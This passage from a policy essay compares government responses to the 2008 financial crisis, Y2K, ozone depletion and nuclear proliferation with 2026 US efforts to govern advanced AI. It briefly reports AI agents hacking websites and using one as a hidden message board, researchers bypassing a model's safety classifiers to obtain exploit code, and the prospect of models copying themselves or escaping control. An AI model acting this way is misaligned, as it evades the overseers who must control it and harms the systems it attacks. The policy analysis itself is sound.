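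The Fed also voted 6–1 in September to change its stress tests, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's estimated losses rose from 3% to 9% of its assets from one year to the next, the average would be 6%, so the bank would have longer to raise capital but would also look safer than it was. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* says the Fed expects little change in total capital, while Barr, who voted against the changes, thinks the new test is significantly weaker. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) reports that on 4 December regulators also finalised changes that give less weight in bank ratings to matters that are not strictly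 financial.

Even the lessons of 2023 are in dispute. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that the Fed ordered a new study because its own staff had done the first one quickly and with a narrow scope. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics suspect that Bowman wants to shift blame away from the earlier loosening, which she voted for. Barr had the opposite interest in 2023 because his predecessor had led that effort, so neither official was well placed to judge the loosening.

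Financial rules are still much stricter than they were in 2007. But Congress loosened Dodd-Frank eight years after passing it, which fits the theory that vigilance fades within about ten years of a disaster. Rules written into law lasted well in South Korea, but a law offers less protection when a rich industry benefits from changing it.

| Task | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Poor before 2007, mixed since | Underrated risky mortgages, then hedge funds and Silicon Valley Bank |
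| Deciding | Good once the panic began | Acted within days or weeks, despite Lehman and Ireland's guarantee |
| Delivering | Good for banks, poor for homeowners | Stopped the panic, but helped far fewer families than planned |
| Coordinating | Good in 2008–2010, weaker since | Agreed swaps and Basel III quickly, then adopted the rules unevenly |
| Learning | Mixed | Made banks safer, then relaxed some of the rules |

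### What a crisis caused by AI would lack

Central bankers could act quickly in 2008 partly because they agreed on what was happening. Economists had studied bank runs for more than a century, and Bernanke was known for his research on the Great Depression. After a serious AI accident, officials might first have to find out whether a model had pursued a goal of its own, someone had misused it, or ordinary software had failed, and much of the evidence would belong to the company that built the model.

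They also had legal authority, much of it dating from the 1930s, that they could use within days. A legislature can grant emergency powers before an AI crisis, but Congress gave the Fed its powers after a catastrophe, and there hasn't been an equivalent one in AI.

The Fed's ability to create money is the advantage that would be hardest to replace in an AI crisis. The Fed can create dollars without limit, and because fear drives a bank run, a believable promise to lend can end it. The extreme case came in 2020, when the Fed calmed the huge corporate bond market mostly by saying it would buy bonds. Reassuring the public would not stop an AI system that had copied itself onto other computers. The nearest equivalent might be the power to shut down data centres quickly, but that would be far more disruptive and would work only on computers the government could find and control.

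Financial tools would be useful if an AI accident caused a panic in the markets, but less useful if AI damaged banks' computers. The Fed could lend to a bank that had lost its records, but the loan would not restore them. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned financial regulators about AI-driven cyberattacks, a week after an intruder forced a Treasury bureau to take some systems offline, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

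Officials were also able to arrange the rescues of Bear Stearns in 2008 and of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023 over weekends, while markets were closed. They would not have that pause with an AI system.

### A Financial Stability Board for AI

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed an international board for AI modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board. This design is attractive because it needs no treaty, can start with a few countries and leaves enforcement to national governments. The board could also copy the list of dangerous banks, in which any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. It could similarly agree that any AI model above a certain level of capability must pass certain tests, so that nobody would have to argue for testing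 each model separately.

The board had advantages that AI governance mostly lacks. Its members already had bank regulators with inspectors and legal powers, and they could compare banks in the same units because losses and capital are both amounts of money. No agreed unit exists for how dangerous an AI model is. The board also grew out of an older forum that regulators had attended for ten years. Chatham House urges governments to build up AI safety institutes and agree procedures before an emergency, because crises mostly empower institutions that already exist.

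Leaving enforcement to governments also lets a large country depart from shared rules. The Financial Stability Board couldn't stop the United States from loosening its bank rules, and an AI board would have even less influence if the United States or China thought that strict rules would make it lose the lead in AI.

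## The year 2000 computer bug, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons

Governments have sometimes prevented a disaster, or appeared to. Commenters on Nate Soares's essay about warning shots suggested the year 2000 computer bug, the treaty protecting the ozone layer and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as cases where governments did better than on COVID-19. All three have gone much better than many experts feared, but governments deserve more credit for some than for others.

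### The year 2000 bug

Memory was expensive in the early decades of computing, so programmers stored years as two digits. In 2000, a program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from 00 could calculate a 40-year-old's age as minus 60. Experts feared that banks would miscalculate interest and that power stations would shut down. But everyone knew when the problem would occur, and programmers could look for faults by setting a computer's clock forward.

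Some programmers had warned about the bug since the 1970s, but most governments did little until the second half of the 1990s. In the United States, a congressional subcommittee gave federal departments letter grades for their progress, and President Clinton appointed a coordinator in 1998. Lawyers and auditors put pressure on companies. Stock market regulators told listed companies to disclose how ready they were, bank examiners checked the banks, and large firms demanded assurances from their suppliers. Congress also passed laws protecting companies that shared information about the bug and limiting lawsuits over failures.

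Estimates of the worldwide cost differ by a factor of about two. The Conversation gives around $300 billion, *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* about $500 billion, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* close to £400 billion, which was then more than $600 billion. Britain alone spent about £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

Not much went wrong because of the year 2000 bug. The failures included satellites that were out of action for hours, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because its computer miscalculated their ages. Some governments had told travellers to avoid Italy and Russia, but those countries and South Korea, which all had reputations for doing little about the bug, also had few failures.

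The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that the threat from the year 2000 bug was overstated and that most of the money spent specifically on it was wasted. He argues that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to switch to "fix on failure", which means repairing systems when they break.

People who think the repairs worked reply, as The CFO does, that the low-spending countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. These countries also benefited from work paid for elsewhere. Motorola's $225 million budget for the bug covered help for its Asian suppliers and support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running. A senior Pentagon official said afterwards that analysts may have wrongly assumed the rest of the world did business the American way.

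Failures before the deadline are one way to test the two explanations. Quiggin's *Y2K* notes that the consultancy Gartner expected about 30% of failures to happen before 2000, because many programs, such as those that handle budgets or expiry dates, work with future dates. Yet 1999 passed without serious incidents, even though many organisations had repaired very little. This is good evidence that the threat was overstated, but it is not conclusive, because a program that controls machinery may use only the current date and so not fail until 2000 begins.

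Comparing similar organisations, such as two schools in the same town, would be a better test of whether the year 2000 repairs were needed than comparing America with Russia, because similar organisations depend on computers to about the same degree. Schools and small firms that did almost nothing to prepare generally had little trouble, which also suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary.

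The faults that testers found are evidence for the other side. In 1998, audits of 100,000 personal computers in Britain found that 25% could not handle the date change and 46% needed some kind of attention. So the bug was real and common, but a fault would not necessarily have caused a disaster, since the owner of an office computer whose clock showed 1900 could often reset it.

Fixing programs only after they fail makes sense when the failures would cost less than the checks. Suppose a company has 100 programs, ten of which will fail, and checking each one costs $10,000. Checking them all costs $1 million, while repairing ten failures at $30,000 each costs $300,000, so it is cheaper to wait. But if one of the ten controls a chemical plant and its failure would cost $50 million, the company should check them all, or at least that one. The repairs to large old systems in banks, utilities and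 governments were therefore probably worth the money, but many other repairs were not. Lawyers and auditors had little reason to draw this distinction, because companies don't get sued for checking too much.

The good outcome of the year 2000 bug is weak evidence about whether governments are competent, since well-prepared and badly prepared countries had much the same result. The repair work is better evidence, because governments and companies finished a huge and tedious technical job on time once they accepted that it was necessary. But they had a fixed deadline, which AI lacks. Companies test AI models before releasing them, which is a little like testing for the bug by setting computer clocks forward, but testers in 1999, unlike AI testers, knew exactly which fault to look for.

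### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted.

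Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. At first, the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Its members tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Governments thus started with a modest commitment based on incomplete evidence and revised it as they learned more, nearly the opposite of how Washington handled swine flu in 1976.

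Banning CFCs was easier because few companies made them. *What does it take to ban a thing?* notes that 18 companies, concentrated in a few rich countries, made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. American companies opposed a ban until 1986, when the largest producer, DuPont, had developed alternatives, and the United States then led the push for one. European governments resisted until their own companies, such as Britain's ICI, also had substitutes.

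Substitutes made it easier for governments to ban CFCs, but regulation also helped to create those substitutes. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again when rules seemed likely. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so companies would have struggled to sell them without a ban.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out could not profit by supplying members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that rich countries paid for. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029,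 including $360 million in new money.

A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that replacing ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060. It estimated that the treaty would prevent $459 billion of damage to fisheries, crops and materials, not counting the roughly 330,000 skin cancer deaths it would also prevent.

The evidence that the treaty worked is unusually strong. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Wang, Solomon and colleagues used computer models to work out the months and altitudes at which ozone should recover first if falling levels of these chemicals were the cause. They found the same pattern in satellite measurements and could distinguish it from natural variation. In 2009, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without controls and found that about two-thirds of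 the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but those already in the air take decades to break down. Their levels over Antarctica are only about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

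The 2026 hole was nonetheless the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, so a single year shows little about whether the treaty is working.

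The treaty also has weaknesses. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they expected this use to shrink and little of the gas to escape. But the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the gas now escapes, compared with the 0.5% they assumed. This could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Aircraft also still carry halon 1301, an ozone-destroying fire suppressant, and its use in aviation was on the agenda again in July 2026, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

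Scientists can detect violations of the CFC ban by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. But at the November 2026 meeting, governments failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but many experts shared the fear. Four countries had the bomb then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Nine have it now, with the addition of China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled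 them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The University of Michigan School of Information credits this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised not to build any and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Almost every country has joined, but governments that never wanted a bomb lost nothing by signing, so the number of members makes the treaty look more effective than it was. It probably helped most where two rivals each wanted to know that the other would not build a bomb.

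The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, inspects members' nuclear sites. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are difficult to make. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme while its declared sites passed inspection. The agency responded in 1997 with stricter rules that give inspectors access to more places, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

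Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for their own, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium but gave up under American pressure. Taiwan shut down its programme in 1988, also under American pressure. Lawrence Chan commented on So8res's essay that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and protected many of the governments they had to persuade.

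It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Canada, never tried, and Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, so weak demand must explain a good deal. Alliances and pressure probably stopped several countries that seriously wanted a bomb. The treaty and inspections gave other countries a warning and a legal reason to object, but they couldn't stop a determined government that was willing to accept the consequences. North Korea, for example, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

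Nuclear inspections cost little compared with an army, but mistakes about nuclear weapons can lead to extremely expensive wars. The United States and Britain justified invading Iraq in 2003 partly on the grounds that it had a nuclear programme, which no longer existed.

By 2026 these arrangements were under strain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China had been expanding its arsenal quickly. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, so the agency lost track of uranium that was already close to weapons grade. Ukraine had given up its Soviet weapons in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia's invasion made such promises look less reliable. Polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb.

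| Task | Year 2000 bug | Ozone layer | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Late, then thorough | Good | Good, except for some secret programmes |
| Deciding | Firm, but covered too much | Good: acted before proof | Good |
| Delivering | Good: finished on time | Good | Mixed: slowed the spread, but five more countries got the bomb |
| Coordinating | Good | Very good: every country joined | Good in the Cold War, weaker by 2026 |
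| Learning | Poor: little study of which repairs mattered | Good, with gaps | Mixed: improved inspections after Iraq |

### Sandberg's rule

The rule that Kaj Sotala recalled in the forum debate, that low demand makes a ban easy, is only part of what Anders Sandberg wrote. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, surveys attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and concludes that bans can work under three conditions:

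- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- nobody wants it, or only a few people do
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement

Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, when people have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved. Sandberg adds that none of the bans was completely effective.

Sandberg thinks the ban on human cloning succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted cloning. Low demand also explains much of the ozone case, because people wanted cold refrigerators and stopped needing CFCs once they had substitutes. Nuclear weapons are the important exception. Several governments wanted them badly, but the necessary materials were rare and hard to produce, and Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions to limit their spread. Weak demand therefore makes a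 ban easier but isn't always necessary.

The table applies the three conditions to several technologies. The judgements are rough, especially for AI.

| Technology | Large, visible infrastructure | Little demand | Few decision-makers | Result of restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Very little use |
| CFCs | Partly: a few large producers | Yes, once substitutes existed | Yes | Nearly ended |
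| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Partly: two superpowers led | Slow spread |
| Encryption software | No | No | No | US export controls failed in the 1990s |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | No | Widespread use |
| Advanced AI | Yes, for now | No | Partly | Not yet known |

The year 2000 bug doesn't belong in the table because nobody wanted the bug, and fixing it took nothing away from anyone. It is therefore a poor guide to whether governments could restrict AI, though it may still help show whether they could organise a large safety effort.

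The technology writer Kevin Kelly is more pessimistic than Sandberg. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he counts about 40 large-scale prohibitions of technologies in the past 1,000 years and finds that they rarely lasted much longer than the technologies would normally have taken to become obsolete. But a list of official bans leaves out technologies that governments or scientists quietly decided not to develop. These are harder to find because they never appeared, so Kelly's list probably understates how often restraint works.

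### What the rule implies for AI

Low demand won't help governments restrict advanced AI, which is already profitable and useful to armies. Sandberg thinks its "immense desirability" makes safety techniques a more plausible answer than a ban. Chan argued that AI research is more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and that it makes money, whereas weapons are expensive to maintain.

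The hardware needed to build AI makes it look more controllable. Companies train frontier models in large data centres full of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. This supply chain is even more concentrated than CFC production was, and a new competitor would need years to replace any part of it. Governments could count the chips and monitor the largest data centres, much as inspectors track uranium.

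*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that chips and data centres should be designed so that regulators can shut them off quickly. This would give officials one of the powers they would otherwise lack in an AI emergency. But the system would also be a tempting target for hackers, and each government would worry that another might control the switch.

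Chips are a weaker point of control than uranium, because the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls to a third every year, developers would need about 400 chips after five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. Controlling chips would then only delay the danger by a few years, unless governments also restricted research on efficiency or kept lowering the threshold for inspection.

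Some people conclude that a lasting ban on advanced AI would require a global police state, because such AI might eventually run on a personal computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that restrictions on other technologies have not led to anything like this. That point is reasonable, but most of those technologies did not become so cheap to build in secret, and a single violation did not threaten everyone. A few leaking refrigerators did little harm to the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol could succeed despite some cheating. If one sufficiently dangerous AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that was 99.5% effective might not be enough.

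The small number of decision-makers is less discouraging. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so those two governments could do much of what the superpowers did about nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union were mostly stopping other countries from getting weapons that the two of them already had. To limit AI, the United States and China would have to restrain their own companies, and neither can expect much from the other's promise without a way to check it.

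The ozone treaty suggests that governments could also change companies' incentives. DuPont accepted a ban on CFCs when it had substitutes to sell. An AI company that could show its models were safe might similarly support rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. That would require a reliable way to show that a powerful model is safe. Regulators had a much easier job with refrigerants, because chemists could measure whether a substitute destroyed ozone.

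## How governments have handled advanced AI so far

The earlier cases are useful only as far as AI resembles a virus, a bank run or a refrigerant. The most direct evidence is what governments have done about AI itself, and they did a good deal in 2026, mostly in the United States. But no AI system has yet caused a great disaster or transformed the economy, so the hardest part is missing from this record. It covers only how governments behave early on, when people dispute the danger and companies understand the technology better than officials do.

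### From Mythos to the June order

President Trump returned to office in 2025 promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way, and he withdrew his predecessor's rules. His action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race that America had to win. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, though results in energy, infrastructure and exports were still to come. So the administration could carry out an AI policy whose aim was to speed AI up.

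In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was held back from wide release. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems first. The White House then began to change course. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had founded under another name in 2023.

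Officials also drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. Industry figures and the investor David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, lobbied against it, and the White House dropped the draft. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to at most 30 days, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

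*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it before other outsiders got it, and help choose the partners who would receive it next. One clause ruled out using the section to create compulsory licensing. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without a statute authorizing one.

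The order was signed eight weeks after Mythos was announced, which is fast for any government, but it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that tended to escape its developers' control, would fall outside it unless the model was also exceptionally good at hacking. South Korea's emergency law after MERS was similarly narrow, covering test kits but not vaccines.

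### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

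Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

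The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

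Officials gave a different account. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The two sides had already clashed earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government put the company on a national security blacklist.

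Anthropic wanted its product back, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But it named the models it tested, which lets rivals check the results, whereas the government's letter contained no technical detail. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon report gave little reason to withdraw the model, and withdrawing it did little to keep the ability from foreign governments, which could use other models.

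The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Officials could not know at first whether the researchers had found a minor gap or part of a large one. A government can restore access to a model after three weeks, but it can't undo a cyberattack. The mistake also did much less harm than the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, which paralysed hundreds of people.

Officials did repeat one error from 1976, which was to act without having agreed what evidence should make them start or stop. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing safeguards on four things:

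- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored close to zero on a scale of added ability. If the government and the companies had agreed on such a scale in May, they might have settled the matter in days.

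The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because people use these models remotely and export rules don't cover remote access. Anthropic complied anyway. Officials also stretched old laws in 2008, but by then a run on the banks was already under way.

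Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, and the company quickly trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, although officials don't normally approve products under a voluntary scheme.

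### Approval without a licence

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. It had been showing them to officials for a month and had not expected severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But the government asked for a limited release, to about 20 partners, and approved each one. OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

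No law required OpenAI to wait. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a rival to withdraw its best models, which probably influenced OpenAI more than the request did. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the June export controls turned the voluntary scheme into compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. CNBC reported in July that the government was now deciding which organisations got early access to new models, but an administration official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

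The administration met or nearly met most of the order's deadlines. In mid-July, about two weeks late, it launched a clearinghouse meant to stop companies and agencies from scanning the same software twice, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. Officials finished the framework for testing models on schedule, by 1 August, but did not publish it. According to the news site Semafor, several leading companies had not seen any details by the day the White House was due to brief them.

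Officials have a reason to keep part of the framework secret, because a developer that knew the tests could prepare a model to score just below the threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but objects to review by discretion, without published thresholds, fixed timelines or anyone to hold accountable. She answers the concern about gaming the tests well by pointing to export rules for encryption. For decades, these stated the key length that triggered controls, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI.

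Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines an administration choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" just before an election and leaving out the other. This is speculation, but nobody outside the process could rule it out. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, notes that in October the public did not even know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

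Saif Khan, who advised on technology under President Biden, told Politico in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS that the administration was unprepared because it had dismissed the risks. He said it had not hired the experts it needed and was left with an "almost vibes-based system". This is only partly fair, because CAISI had worked with developers for nearly two years and tested Fable 5's new safeguards within a fortnight. The government had people who could examine a model, but no agreed rule for how to act on their findings.

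### A pledge with deadlines

By autumn the administration had moved back towards trusting the companies. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have its board review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the promises "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

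The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. They agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. An independent committee of each board should also meet by the end of January to check compliance. The last of these steps is due four months after the signing, a much faster pace than American regulators have kept with Basel III.

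The drawback of this speed is that the companies will write the standards and choose the auditors. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the ratings were far too generous. An auditor that depends on an AI company for its fees would have the same incentive to be lenient. Companies still have some reason to take the audits seriously, since they saw in June what the government could do to one of them, but breaking the accord is not illegal.

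Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report on the risks. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February. Under its charter, the task force will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, said the effort lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

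The main actions so far differ a great deal in speed and in legal basis.

| Action in 2026 | How fast | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Eight weeks after Mythos | The president's authority over agencies, not over companies |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Three days after release | A 2018 law, in a disputed first use |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Immediate | None: a request |
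| Testing framework, 1 August | On time | Voluntary and unpublished |
| White House accord, 29 September | First deadlines three to four months later | None: a promise |
| Three bills in Congress, December | Not yet law | Would create one |

### Three bills and a slow Senate

Congress moved faster than usual in the summer. On 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft appeared, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with other members of both parties. The August recess followed, along with a run of bad news about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

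A swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 4 September Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without making it public. Congress was on holiday when these warnings came, and Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted that the Senate would not return until 14 September.

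*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, giving the administration's current practice a legal basis. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves out binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

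Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those rules would apply from around the end of 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about ten weeks. At that pace it would release seven or eight more model generations before the rules applied, so the regulator would have to write tests for systems that nobody can describe yet.

Voters want something done about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a law that Trump opposed would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some incoming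 committee leaders have also lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. This is a small obstacle compared with a veto, but similar coordination problems made Canada's provinces slow to share data before COVID-19.

### From WannaCry to AI agents

Cyberattacks are the one existing kind of emergency that advanced AI makes worse, so governments had a chance to prepare. Britain's preparations date largely from WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the health service's hospital trusts in England. Chatham House recounts that some trusts switched off their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them. The attack cost the health service £92 million.

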